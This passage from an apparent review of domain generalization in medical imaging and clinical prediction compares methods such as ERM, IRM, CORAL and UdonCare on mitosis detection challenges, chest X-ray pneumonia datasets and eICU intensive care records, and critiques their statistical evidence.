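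Until someone runs that test, the full HISTOPANTUM scores are weak evidence that ARM or any other specialized algorithm beats ERM. ARM also had the advantage of using unlabelled test images.

### MIDOG 2021: one hospital, six scanners

The MIDOG (mitosis domain generalization) challenges provide an independent check because entrants never see the test images. Teams submit finished software, which the organizers run once on the final test set. This prevents teams from tuning on that set, but entries differ in many ways, so a winning score does not show which component helped.

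The first challenge isolated the effect of the scanner. *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022) describes 300 breast cancer cases from Utrecht, which the organizers assigned to scanners at random so that patients, staining and labelling did not differ systematically between domains. The 200 training cases came from four scanners, and the cases from one of these had no labels. The 80 final test cases came from that scanner, one of the other three and two new ones.

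The organizers also supplied a reference model that applied DANN's idea to scanners instead of hospitals. *Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm* (Wilm, Marzahl and colleagues, 2021) compared it with two simpler versions. The table shows F1 scores.

| Test scanner | Role in training | No augmentation or normalization | With both | Domain-adversarial reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
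| Hamamatsu XR | labelled | 0.765 | 0.768 | 0.783 |
| Leica GT450 | unlabelled images only | 0.426 | 0.699 | 0.697 |
| 3DHISTECH Panoramic 1000 | none | 0.693 | 0.646 | 0.734 |
| Hamamatsu RS | none | 0.562 | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| All | | 0.628 | 0.698 | 0.718 |

Augmentation and normalization together added 0.070, and adversarial training added 0.020. Almost all of the gain from adversarial training came from one new scanner, with none on the other. The challenge paper gives the same overall scores but different scores for each scanner, so this difference between scanners is uncertain. Its 95% intervals for the two models mostly overlap, at 0.665–0.762 and 0.639–0.745.

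Four of the 12 teams in the published comparison beat the reference model. The winner scored 0.748 and the runner-up 0.747. The winning team mixed low-frequency components, which carry much of the colour, between images. The runner-up normalized the stain, and the third-place team used a neural network to generate images in other scanners' styles. All three also trained their models to outline dividing cells rather than only locate them. Two teams used domain-adversarial training and scored 0.701 and 0.671, below the reference model.

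### MIDOG 2022: new tumours and species

The second challenge supplied 405 training cases from six domains, five of them labelled, and tested entries on 100 cases of ten tumour types. The winning entry scored 0.764 and the runner-up 0.757. The winning team came from the TIA Centre at the University of Warwick, and its lead author, Mostafa Jahanifar, is also a joint first author of HistoDomainBed. The team used stain and colour augmentation, combined several models, and averaged predictions over altered copies of each test image (test-time augmentation). The runner-up used colour augmentation but no stain-specific method.

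An updated domain-adversarial reference model with stain augmentation scored 0.714 and outscored seven of the nine teams. The challenge did not test this model without the adversarial part, so the result does not show how much that part contributed. Three teams used other techniques aimed at domain generalization, such as an additional classifier that predicts the tumour domain, and finished sixth, seventh and last.

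More varied training data probably helped. The 2021 reference model, trained only on breast cancer, scored 0.513 on the new test set, while its successor scored 0.714. On feline lymphoma, the scores were 0.08 and 0.66. Some of the improvement could come from the added stain augmentation.

The test also included a new hospital, University Hospital Erlangen in Germany. Its two kinds of brain tumour, astrocytoma and meningioma, were among the hardest domains, with best scores of 0.65 and 0.71 in the main track, but the best score on its bladder cancer images was 0.81. The brain tumour images came from a scanner absent from the training data, while the bladder cancer images came from one that was included. Scanner and tumour type may therefore matter more here than the hospital.

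Imperfect labels also limit the scores, so a model that falls short of 1 has not necessarily failed to generalize. After the challenge, Aubreville and colleagues restained the slides with a marker for dividing cells to help relabel them. Against these new labels, the two main experts' original judgements scored 0.736 and 0.700, and the majority vote used to grade the challenge entries scored 0.761.

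### MIDOG 2025: outside the hotspots

Earlier challenges used only hotspots, the regions where a pathologist expected the most dividing cells. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest edition with published results, which added random regions and regions full of look-alikes. That edition covered 122 patients and 12 tumour types. Ten of the types came from the 2022 test, and the other two, both human cancers, came from a new partner, the University of Szeged in Hungary.

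Most teams trained on MIDOG++, an enlarged version of the 2022 training data. *A bag of tricks for real-time Mitotic Figure detection* (2025), an entrant's paper, reports that it contains 503 specimens with 11,937 dividing cells. That entrant also added patches of dead tissue and debris as examples of what not to detect.

The best entry scored 0.740 and the organizers' baseline 0.688. The average team's results differed sharply by region:

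| Region | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 0.735 | 0.805 | 0.682 |
| Random | 0.638 | 0.614 | 0.685 |
| Rich in look-alikes | 0.479 | 0.400 | 0.662 |

Recall, the share of dividing cells that a model finds, barely changed between hotspots and the hardest regions, but precision, the share of its detections that are correct, halved. The share of detections that were wrong rose from 19.5% to 60%, which the organizers describe as a 208% rise in the false positive rate.

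Some of that rise may occur because the hardest regions contained the fewest dividing cells. If a model finds 68 of 100 dividing cells and raises 17 false alarms, its precision is 0.80. If it finds the same share in a region with only 25 dividing cells, it finds 17, and the same 17 false alarms reduce its precision to 0.50. The low precision is still a practical problem when scanning whole slides, because most tissue lies outside the hotspots.

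Tumour type again made a large difference. The median team's F1 ranged from 0.444 on human glioblastoma, a brain cancer, to 0.808 on canine hemangiosarcoma, a cancer of blood vessels. The glioblastoma images came from the new partner and a high-resolution scanner, but they contained only 36 dividing cells, so the score is imprecise and the reason it was low is unclear.

The organizers' overview of the detection methods mentions no invariance penalties. The winning team combined three models and used test-time augmentation. To test whether such techniques helped, Aubreville and colleagues reran the submitted software with individual parts switched off. Combining models raised F1 by 1.5 points on average, and by 2.2 in regions with many look-alikes. Test-time augmentation added 0.3 points on average and almost nothing for the median team, although three of the top five detection teams had used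 it.

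## Chest X-rays from four hospital systems

The main chest X-ray benchmark combines four public datasets in which between 1.3% and 7.4% of X-rays carry a pneumonia label. Because the rate varies, a model can gain by recognizing which dataset an X-ray came from, unlike in Camelyon17, where half the patches at every hospital show tumour. No special method reliably beat ordinary training (ERM) on the X-ray benchmark. Part of the difficulty is that "pneumonia" has a slightly different meaning in each dataset.

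### How unequal prevalence inflates a score

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 frontal X-rays in their pneumonia study, which showed that a network can perform better by recognizing the hospital. They divided the Mount Sinai and NIH patients into groups for training (70%), tuning (10%) and testing (20%), and kept all the Indiana images for the external pneumonia test. The network was a DenseNet-121 initialized with ImageNet weights.

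The network trained on both hospitals scored an AUROC of 0.931 on their pooled test images, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images. Networks trained on one hospital did about as well on new images from that hospital, scoring 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at the NIH. The pooled score is higher because, in nearly three-quarters of the pooled pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the ill patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so recognizing the hospital is enough to rank them correctly.

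For its resampling experiment, Zech's team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every set overall, but its split between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC on new images from both | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
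| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gain at the network's own hospitals is clear, but the loss in Indiana is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% intervals there were 0.645–0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552–0.730 for the lowest-scoring one.

Removing the most obvious clues from the X-rays would not stop the network from identifying the hospital. One clue it used was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

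The same problem can arise within one hospital. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A method that compares hospitals has no labels to distinguish the two departments.

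### The four datasets

The benchmark's four datasets include the NIH images but not those from Mount Sinai or Indiana. The counts and pneumonia rates below come from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 comparison, which used only frontal images.

| Dataset | Hospital | Years | Frontal images | Source of labels | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 2011–2016 | 249,995 | software that reads reports | 7.4% |
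| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 2002–2017 | 191,229 | software that reads reports | 2.5% |
| ChestX-ray8 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 1992–2015 | 112,120 | software that reads reports | 1.3% |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain | 2009–2017 | 99,934 | physicians for 27% of reports, a neural network for the rest | 4.9% |

The patients differ too. People over 80 make up 22.6% of patients in PadChest and 1.0% in ChestX-ray8. Oedema, or fluid in the lungs, appears in 26.0% of CheXpert images and 1.2% of PadChest images. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) built MIMIC-CXR by selecting patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department, then gathering all their chest X-rays from the same six-year period. This may help explain why the dataset has the highest pneumonia rate.

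Most of the labels come from the radiologist's written report rather than a new reading of the image. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes software that finds each mention of a disease, classifies it as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the mentions into one label. For example, if a report notes a pattern that can occur with an unusual infection, the software marks pneumonia as uncertain. Pneumonia was positive in 2.44% of the training studies and uncertain in another 8.34%, so counting uncertain cases as positive more than quadruples the pneumonia rate, to 10.8%. The 2.5% rate in Zhang's comparison suggests that the team counted uncertain cases as negative.

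Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) labelled ChestX-ray8 using software that discards negated and uncertain mentions of disease in radiology reports. They checked the software against human annotations of reports from Indiana. It found 93% of the pneumonia cases, but about a third of its pneumonia labels were wrong. The test included only 40 true cases of pneumonia.

For *PadChest*, Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019) had physicians label 27,593 Spanish reports, then trained a neural network on them to label the rest. They separate findings, which are visible in the image, from diagnoses such as pneumonia, which also depend on symptoms, laboratory tests and a physical exam. They doubt that software could match doctors on such diagnoses from X-rays alone.

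### Eight methods tested on PadChest

Zhang's team trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, used ChestX-ray8 for validation, and tested on PadChest, which earlier work had found the hardest of the four to transfer to. The team also ran the methods on intensive care records and artificially altered data.

The eight methods were ERM, GroupDRO, IRM, VREx, RVP, CORAL, MLDG and IGA, which aligns the gradients from different hospitals. All used a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet and trained on images with random flips, small rotations and crops. For each method, the team tried ten random settings, kept the best, and repeated the search five times. ERM therefore had no tuning advantage, unlike in the first Camelyon17 results.

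Models predicted eight labels at once (seven abnormalities and "no finding") in one version of the task and only pneumonia in the other. The table gives the average AUROC on PadChest, with the standard deviation over the five searches in brackets. "Training" means the team selected models using held-back data from the two training hospitals, and "validation" means it used ChestX-ray8.

| Method | Eight labels, training | Eight labels, validation | Pneumonia, training | Pneumonia, validation |
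|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.862 (0.007) | 0.845 (0.014) | 0.718 (0.053) | 0.697 (0.046) |
| IRM | 0.857 (0.019) | 0.846 (0.011) | 0.711 (0.076) | 0.693 (0.029) |
| GroupDRO | 0.856 (0.004) | 0.860 (0.009) | 0.725 (0.048) | 0.730 (0.034) |
| CORAL | 0.855 (0.010) | 0.850 (0.009) | 0.756 (0.007) | 0.735 (0.017) |
| RVP | 0.847 (0.019) | 0.838 (0.015) | 0.727 (0.026) | 0.725 (0.051) |
| VREx | 0.846 (0.006) | 0.844 (0.012) | 0.719 (0.029) | 0.712 (0.034) |
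| MLDG | 0.803 (0.009) | 0.805 (0.023) | 0.600 (0.035) | 0.578 (0.039) |
| IGA | 0.794 (0.028) | 0.780 (0.015) | 0.639 (0.051) | 0.643 (0.055) |
| OracleID | 0.894 (0.006) | 0.894 (0.006) | 0.841 (0.022) | 0.841 (0.022) |
| OracleMerged | 0.900 (0.004) | 0.900 (0.004) | 0.812 (0.020) | 0.812 (0.020) |

With eight labels and models selected on data from the training hospitals, no method beat ERM. ERM scored 0.032 below the oracle trained only on PadChest, a gap of nearly eight standard errors, so the change of hospital lowers the score. For pneumonia alone, the gap was 0.123.

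CORAL scores 0.038 higher than ERM on pneumonia, but this lead is not distinguishable from chance. With five searches per method, the standard error of the lead is about 0.024, so the lead is 1.6 standard errors. It would have to be about 2.8 standard errors to be distinguishable from chance, because there are so few searches and the two methods' scores vary by such different amounts. If CORAL's true lead were 0.038, the team would have needed about 16 searches per method for a good chance of confirming it.

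The spreads may be stronger evidence for CORAL. Its pneumonia scores varied much less between searches than ERM's, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. A hospital that trains one model might value this consistency even if the average were no higher. However, CORAL was no more consistent than ERM on eight labels, so the advantage may not hold for other tasks.

The evidence that ERM does better is stronger for some methods. MLDG trailed ERM by 0.118 on pneumonia, or about four standard errors, and by more than eleven standard errors on eight labels. IGA and VREx were also clearly worse than ERM on eight labels under training-hospital selection. ERM was not clearly different from IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL or RVP in that column.

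The apparent winner depends on the selection rule. With ChestX-ray8 as the validation hospital, GroupDRO led ERM on eight labels by 0.860 to 0.845. That lead is two standard errors, slightly too small to be convincing. It is also mostly due to a drop in ERM's score from 0.862 under the other rule, and GroupDRO's 0.860 is no better than that earlier score.

Selecting models on data from a separate hospital lowered the average in 12 of the 16 chest X-ray comparisons, although it had seemed to help on Camelyon17. ChestX-ray8 may be a poor guide to PadChest because its patients are younger and its pneumonia labels are less reliable.

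With only two training hospitals, the domain generalization methods have little variation to learn from. Even in the simplified setting that Rosenfeld's team studied, IRM's guarantee would cover only one spurious feature. MLDG can simulate only the shifts from Boston to Stanford and from Stanford to Boston. The experiment fairly tests these methods when they are trained on two American datasets, but it can't show how they would perform with ten hospitals.

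### When the same label means different things

Adding the other hospitals' training data to PadChest's own lowered the oracle's average pneumonia score from 0.841 to 0.812. The difference is 2.2 standard errors, so it could be chance. If it is real, one possible reason is that the label "pneumonia" means something different in the other datasets.

In CheXpert, the definition of a positive case can greatly affect a model's AUROC. Suppose a model reproduces the strict labels, giving a score of 1 to the 2.44% of cases labeled positive and 0 to all others. Its AUROC is 1.00. If a second hospital had the same patients but counted uncertain cases as positive, the model's AUROC there would be only 0.61, because it gives uncertain cases the same score as negative ones. A real model would probably give many uncertain cases intermediate scores and lose less. But penalizing differences between training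 hospitals could not reveal which definition a new hospital uses.

Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate is probably due partly to labelling that was more liberal than at the NIH or in Indiana. Zech's team counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays also came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department.

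Cohen and colleagues tried to separate changes in labels from changes in images. They trained networks on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. Before comparing the predictions, they adjusted each network's threshold on the test data, so a badly placed threshold could not explain disagreement. Predictions transferred best between datasets for an enlarged heart, oedema and fluid around the lungs. They transferred worst for "infiltration", a loose term for a hazy area in the lung, with results inverted between PadChest and the NIH data.

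Networks that scored well did not always agree about individual patients. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, agreement was between 75% and 86% for networks that differed only in their random seed. It was often much lower between networks trained on different datasets, even when both scored well. Cohen's team takes this as evidence that the networks had learned different concepts under the same name.

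Human readers disagree too. Three raters who examined NIH images for another project disagreed about lung opacity in 10% of cases and about nodules or masses in 6%. Two automatic labelling tools applied to the MIMIC-CXR reports differed less, on at most 2.6% of reports for any finding. Cohen's team concludes that the problem is mainly how radiologists judge and describe images. But Irvin and colleagues found a large difference between similar tools on Stanford reports. Their tool detected mentions of pneumonia with an F1 of 0.992, compared with 0.660 for the NIH's, measured against labelling conventions that the Stanford team had chosen.

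The old and new pneumonia labels for the same NIH images agree poorly, with an F1 of 10%. The new labels came from a competition in which a radiologist marked lung opacity, and Cohen's team used that mark as the label for pneumonia as well. Because many conditions other than pneumonia cause opacities, the low agreement shows that datasets can use one name for different things. It does not show that radiologists disagree about pneumonia 90% of the time.

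This affects how to interpret the oracle results. Zhang's team points out that a hospital could train on its own data, which worked better than domain generalization in almost all the tests. Cohen's team argues against adapting a model to local data, because the model may simply learn the local labelling habits. Both can be right, because OracleID's 0.841 shows how well a model can predict PadChest's pneumonia labels, and some of its lead over ERM may come from copying those labels more closely rather than from finding more pneumonia. Having an independent panel of radiologists label test images from all four hospitals would help determine how much of the lead comes from each.

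### When a second hospital makes a model worse

Adding hospitals should give a model more varied data to learn from, but label prevalence differs between hospitals. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained some networks on one of the four datasets and others on that dataset plus a second. They tested both versions on new patients from both hospitals. The 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 comparisons, each run with three random seeds.

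The researchers divided the test patients into four groups, the ill and the healthy at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 comparisons (43%), even though the added data came from one of the two test hospitals. When they kept the total number of training images fixed, the share rose to 51%.

Suppose 20% of patients at hospital A have pneumonia, compared with 2% at hospital B. At both hospitals, a certain shadow appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 6% of those without it. The model flags a patient when the probability of pneumonia is above 50%.

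A model trained only on hospital A learns that a patient with the shadow has a 71% chance of pneumonia, so it flags everyone with the shadow at either hospital. At B, it correctly classifies 60% of ill patients and 94% of healthy ones. A model trained on both hospitals can tell which images come from B and learn that the shadow means only a 17% chance of pneumonia there, so it flags nobody at B. Overall accuracy at B rises from 93% to 98%, but accuracy among B's ill patients falls from 60% to zero.

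Compton's team looked for this pattern by separating patients whose diagnosis would be guessed correctly from their hospital, such as healthy patients at B, from those whose diagnosis would be guessed wrong, such as ill patients at B. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose in the first group and fell in the second. For most diseases, adding a hospital also did more harm when the disease was rarer there than at the original hospital.

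A simple classifier applied to the networks' features identified the source hospital of an image almost perfectly, even for hospitals that the network had never trained on. Another network, trained to identify the source, distinguished MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from those in the other two datasets with 99.6% accuracy using only the central 8×8 pixels.

Some of the harm may come from the threshold. In the example, the model still ranks B's patients as before, and a lower threshold at B would catch the same ill patients again. Worst-group accuracy falls both in this case and when the model gets worse at recognizing disease, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Worst-group accuracy was also low in general, with a median of 16% for pneumonia.

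One remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the rates match. If B had 1,000 patients, 20 of them ill, this would mean discarding 900 of the 980 healthy ones. Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had hurt performance, but the two-hospital model then beat the original one in only 33 of those. Balancing reduced performance in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it discards so much data.

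These tests all used hospitals that had supplied training data, so they do not show that adding a second hospital's data hurts performance at an unseen hospital. Zech's results suggest it may help. In Indiana, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815, compared with 0.756 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.725 for the NIH alone, though the intervals overlap.

### CIV-DG: treating the hospital as an instrument

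Bai, Su and Nie (2026), in *CIV-DG*, try to account for the fact that different patients go to different hospitals. They borrow the idea of an instrumental variable, which statisticians use to separate causes from correlations. An instrument changes one thing and affects the outcome only through that thing. Their instrument is the hospital, which changes how an image looks but, they assume, does not itself change the diagnosis.

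Hospitals also attract different patients, so CIV-DG compares patients of the same sex and similar age. If y is the true label and p the predicted probability, the error is e = y − p. The method requires that

E[e | hospital, age, sex] = E[e | age, sex],

which means that the average error within each age and sex group should be the same at every hospital. Suppose that predictions for women over 70 are on average 3 points too low at one hospital and 5 points too high at another. CIV-DG penalizes that difference. During training, a second network searches for such patterns in the errors, and the main model then adjusts to reduce them along with the ordinary loss.

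The assumptions are hard to defend for these datasets. Age and sex do not capture how ill a patient is, and MIMIC-CXR's patients were selected through the emergency department. The labels also come from different software and radiologists, so the hospital can affect the label without changing the image.

The condition does not rule out the hospital shortcut either. If 10% of women over 70 have pneumonia at one hospital and 2% at another, a model could recognize the hospital and predict those rates. Its average error would be zero at both, which satisfies the condition.

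Bai's team tested the method on ChestX-ray8, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, leaving out each dataset in turn, and averaged the results of five runs. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ERM | 80.1 |
| Instrument without age and sex | 81.4 |
| CIV-DG with a random instrument | 82.5 |
| SWAD, which averages network weights | 82.6 |
| LISA | 82.9 |
| DFR, which retrains the last layer | 83.1 |
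| AdFair-CLIP | 83.5 |
| CIV-DG | 84.2 |

CIV-DG beats ERM by 4.0 points, but the version with a random instrument already beats it by 2.4. A random instrument carries no information about the hospital, so more than half of the improvement must come from something else. Using the real hospital labels adds 1.7 points, which is large compared with the variation between runs.

The paper does not describe how ERM or the other baselines were tuned. For CIV-DG, the team chose the penalty strength from three values using data from the training hospitals, which is a legitimate selection rule. The paper reports ERM only in the experiment that removes parts of CIV-DG, and it does not specify whether ERM received each patient's age and sex, as CIV-DG did.

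The training recipe may also put ERM at a disadvantage. For the X-rays, the team froze a pretrained network called MedCLIP and trained only a small network on top, whereas Zhang's team trained the whole DenseNet. If MedCLIP's pretraining included images from the test hospitals' datasets, the test would not be strict domain generalization for any method built on it. The team also did not use PadChest, so all three of its test hospitals are American and its scores cannot be compared with the 0.862 that ERM reached in Spain.

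## Intensive care records: when the held-out hospitals are not different

Zhang and colleagues also ran the eight methods from their chest X-ray comparison on intensive care records. A model trained the ordinary way (ERM) without any patients from the American South scored an AUROC of 0.879 at hospitals there, while a model trained on the South's own patients scored 0.852. Since there was no drop in performance for the special methods to correct, the team created artificial shifts to test them. Later studies found real drops, mostly by training models on one database and testing them on another.

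### Predicting death from the first 48 hours

The records come from eICU, a public database of more than 200,000 intensive care admissions to over 200 American hospitals. The task is to use a patient's first 48 hours of data to predict whether they will die in hospital. Zhang's team selected patients using the rules in *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset* (2019), which keep each adult's first intensive care stay and exclude anyone who died within the 48 hours. That left 30,680 patients, of whom 11.5% died.

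The model receives hourly values such as heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, along with age, sex, height, weight and admission diagnosis. It is a recurrent network, which reads the hours in order. The domains are regions rather than single hospitals:

| Region | Role | Hospitals | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest | training | 69 | 10,985 | 9.4% |
| West | training | 41 | 4,527 | 14.4% |
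| Northeast | training | 13 | 2,495 | 13.2% |
| Not recorded | validation | 25 | 1,846 | 12.7% |
| South | test | 52 | 10,827 | 11.7% |

The team held out the South because its patients looked the most distinct. African Americans make up 20.8% of patients there and between 2.4% and 8.3% in the other groups.

### Why this split cannot rank the methods

A model trained on all the regions, including the South, scored 0.878, almost exactly the same as ERM. Southern patients therefore added almost nothing that the model had not learned from the other regions. The South-only model probably scored lower because it was trained on fewer patients (10,827, compared with 18,007 for ERM).

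An earlier study shows how much the number of patients matters. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, trained a simple model on half of 46 eICU hospitals and tested it on the other half. It scored 0.849 at the largest test hospital. A model trained only on that hospital's patients scored 0.614 at first and 0.796 after training on 2,400 patients.

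When there is no shift to overcome, discarding unstable features cannot improve results and may remove useful information. The seven specialized methods scored between 0.856 and 0.876 in the South. MLDG came closest to ERM, but this shows only that it did little harm. Scores in the South fell when Zhang's team strengthened the penalties, and the best results came from penalties so weak that the methods were nearly the same as ERM.

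The regional average can still hide differences between hospitals. In Johnson's study, AUROC at individual held-out hospitals ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. Chance explains part of this range, since a hospital with 500 patients and 50 deaths would have a standard error of about 0.035. Calibration also varied, with actual deaths ranging from 56% to 143% of the number the model predicted.

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) suggest that the regions differ so little for a model because eICU has so many hospitals that almost every test hospital may resemble at least one training hospital. Zhang's three training regions, for example, contain 123 hospitals.

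### A false feature that reverses

To create a shift, Zhang's team gave the model a misleading input, a copy of the outcome with some of its values flipped. In the most extreme version, the flip probabilities were 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in the three training regions, 0.5 in the validation region and 0.9 in the South.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die. With a flip probability of 0.1, the clue marks 90 of the patients who die and 90 of the 900 who survive, so half the marked patients die. Of the 820 unmarked patients, 10 die, or 1.2%. With a flip probability of 0.9, the pattern reverses, so 1.2% of marked patients die and half of unmarked patients do. A model that learned in training to predict death from the clue alone would have an AUROC of 0.10 in the South.

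The clue's reliability varies between the training regions, as IRM requires. In this example, the death rate among marked patients is 100% with no flips, 50% when the flip probability is 0.1, and 31% when it is 0.2.

ERM fell to 0.305, while the best special methods, IGA and RVP, reached about 0.40. Their leads over ERM are about three and four standard errors, so they are probably real, but both methods still ranked patients worse than random guessing would. A model that never saw the clue scored 0.879.

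The table shows how the results changed with the flip probabilities and the model selection rule. "Best special" is the highest test score among the seven methods, so it slightly overstates how well they perform.

| Flip probabilities in training | ERM, chosen on training regions | Best special | ERM, chosen on validation region | Best special |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) | 0.678 | 0.733 (IRM) |
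| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) | 0.697 | 0.757 (IGA) |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) | 0.865 | 0.868 (IRM) |

In the first row, changing the selection rule raised ERM's score by 0.373, about four times the largest gain from changing the method. The clue is useless in the validation region, so models that depend on it score badly there and are not selected. Selecting on held-back data from the training regions favours those models instead.

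The researchers placed the validation region halfway between the training regions and the South, but a real developer can't count on finding a hospital where a false clue no longer predicts the outcome. On the chest X-rays, where nobody had arranged the shift, using a separate validation hospital usually lowered the score.

In the last row, the clue is wrong about as often as it is right in the pooled training data, so ERM makes little use of it and special methods have little to correct.

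### More variety between the training regions

A subtler version added random noise to a real feature, the patient's weight on admission. The noise averaged λ for patients who died and −λ for those who survived. In training, λ averaged 1, so patients who died appeared heavier, but in the South it was −1, so they appeared lighter.

When λ was 0.5, 1 and 1.5 in the three training regions, ERM scored 0.388. When the values were further apart, at 0, 1 and 2, ERM scored 0.556 and RVP 0.655. RVP's lead of 0.099 is about five standard errors and is one of the clearest gains for a special method in the study. But spreading the values further apart raised ERM's own score by 0.168, even though the average strength of the false link was the same. With λ at 0, one region had no false link, which gave every method evidence against relying on weight.

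More variety among the training regions did not always help. When λ averaged 2 in training, every method scored below 0.29 under training-region selection, no matter how far apart the regions were.

### Making sex a misleading clue

The team's last type of shift changed which patients were in the data rather than their recorded values. The researchers discarded patients until the share with the outcome differed between men and women, then reversed or removed that difference at the test site. They did this for both the intensive care records and the pneumonia X-rays:

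| Share with the outcome | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, men | 80%, 70%, 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Deaths, women | 5%, 10%, 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Pneumonia, men | 20%, 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Pneumonia, women | 2%, 3% | 4% | 5% |

If women in the South died at the region's average rate, raising their death rate in the data to 50% meant discarding the records of about 87% of the women who survived.

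Without the patient's sex as an input, ERM scored 0.766 on the intensive care records and the best special method scored 0.782, with models selected on the training regions. Adding sex lowered the scores to 0.652 and 0.657 and made ERM's errors more unequal between men and women. At the threshold that maximized F1, the share of deaths ERM correctly predicted was 25 percentage points higher for men than for women without sex as an input, and 53 points higher with it.

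Zhang and colleagues' X-ray results don't support their conclusion that giving a model the misleading feature hurts its performance. ERM scored 0.640 without the patient's sex as an input and 0.669 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps the network could already infer sex from the image.

No special method was reliably better on either dataset. The largest lead was on X-rays, where VREx scored 0.682 and ERM scored 0.624 when the validation hospital was used to select models and sex was withheld. That lead is 2.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence because it is the largest from 56 comparisons. The team also found no method that clearly improved both accuracy and equality between the sexes.

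### UdonCare: a large gap in the same database

A different task on eICU produced a large gap between regions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, predicted whether patients would return to hospital within a set period. Their method, UdonCare, does not need hospital labels because it defines domains by patients' illnesses:

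1. It starts from a standard tree of diagnoses, in which heart failure, for example, is a branch with many subtypes.
2. It merges related diagnoses whose learned features are similar, and keeps the others separate.
3. It assigns each patient to every resulting group that contains one of the patient's diagnoses.
4. A network turns these group memberships into a list of numbers, r, meant to capture what is specific to the groups.
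5. UdonCare removes from the patient's features, p, the part that points in the same direction as r, and predicts from the rest.

If p is (3, 4) and r is (2, 0), the shared part is (3, 0), which leaves (0, 4) for the prediction. The method assumes the outcome can be predicted without the part it removes. This is a strong assumption when the groups are diseases, since a diagnosis can itself affect the chance of readmission.

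The table compares this experiment with Zhang's original split. Scores are AUROC in per cent, and ERM in Hu's column is the unadjusted model.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out region | South | Midwest |
| Training regions | Midwest, West, Northeast | South, West, Northeast |
| Outcome | death in hospital | readmission |
| Main inputs | hourly measurements | diagnosis and treatment codes |
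| ERM | 87.9 | 51.3 |
| IRM | 87.0 | 58.3 |
| UdonCare | – | 62.1 |
| Model trained on the held-out region | 85.2 | 69.3 |

UdonCare closed 60% of the 18-point gap between ERM and the oracle, and IRM closed 39%. DANN and MLDG gained only about three points over ERM. The strongest competing method, ManyDG, which treats every patient as a separate domain, scored 60.2.

The two experiments differ in held-out region, outcome and inputs, so we can't tell which of these caused the gap. The inputs are a plausible cause, because a blood pressure of 80 means much the same everywhere, but hospitals can differ in which diagnoses they record and how they code treatments. Zhang's data also included an admission diagnosis, but were mainly measurements.

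ERM's score of 51.3 is barely better than guessing, so the baseline is hard to trust without more detail. Hu's team does not report how the same model did on new patients from its training regions, where it might also have been weak. The team used a standard software package's settings for most of the training and does not describe tuning each baseline separately. UdonCare also had extra information from the diagnosis tree.

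The reported standard deviations are only 0.06 to 0.24 points, so seed noise does not explain UdonCare's lead. Zhang's standard deviations on the original split were roughly 1 to 2 points, partly because that team redrew the data splits and settings for each repeat. Holding out the other three regions in turn would show whether UdonCare's advantage depends on the Midwest. Hu's main experiments do not test this because they divide patients from a single Boston hospital by insurance or year of admission.

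### Training on three databases and testing on a fourth

Rockenschaub and colleagues looked for larger differences by combining eICU with databases from Boston (MIMIC-IV), Amsterdam (AUMCdb) and Switzerland (HiRID). After exclusions they had 311,400 stays. They used vital signs, laboratory tests and basic patient details to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis (a dangerous response to infection).

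Models trained on one database often did much worse on another. The largest drop was 0.21, for a kidney injury model trained on Amsterdam data and tested on eICU. Models trained on three databases together usually did as well at the new site as the model trained on the best single database for that site. This is useful because a developer would not know in advance which database was best.

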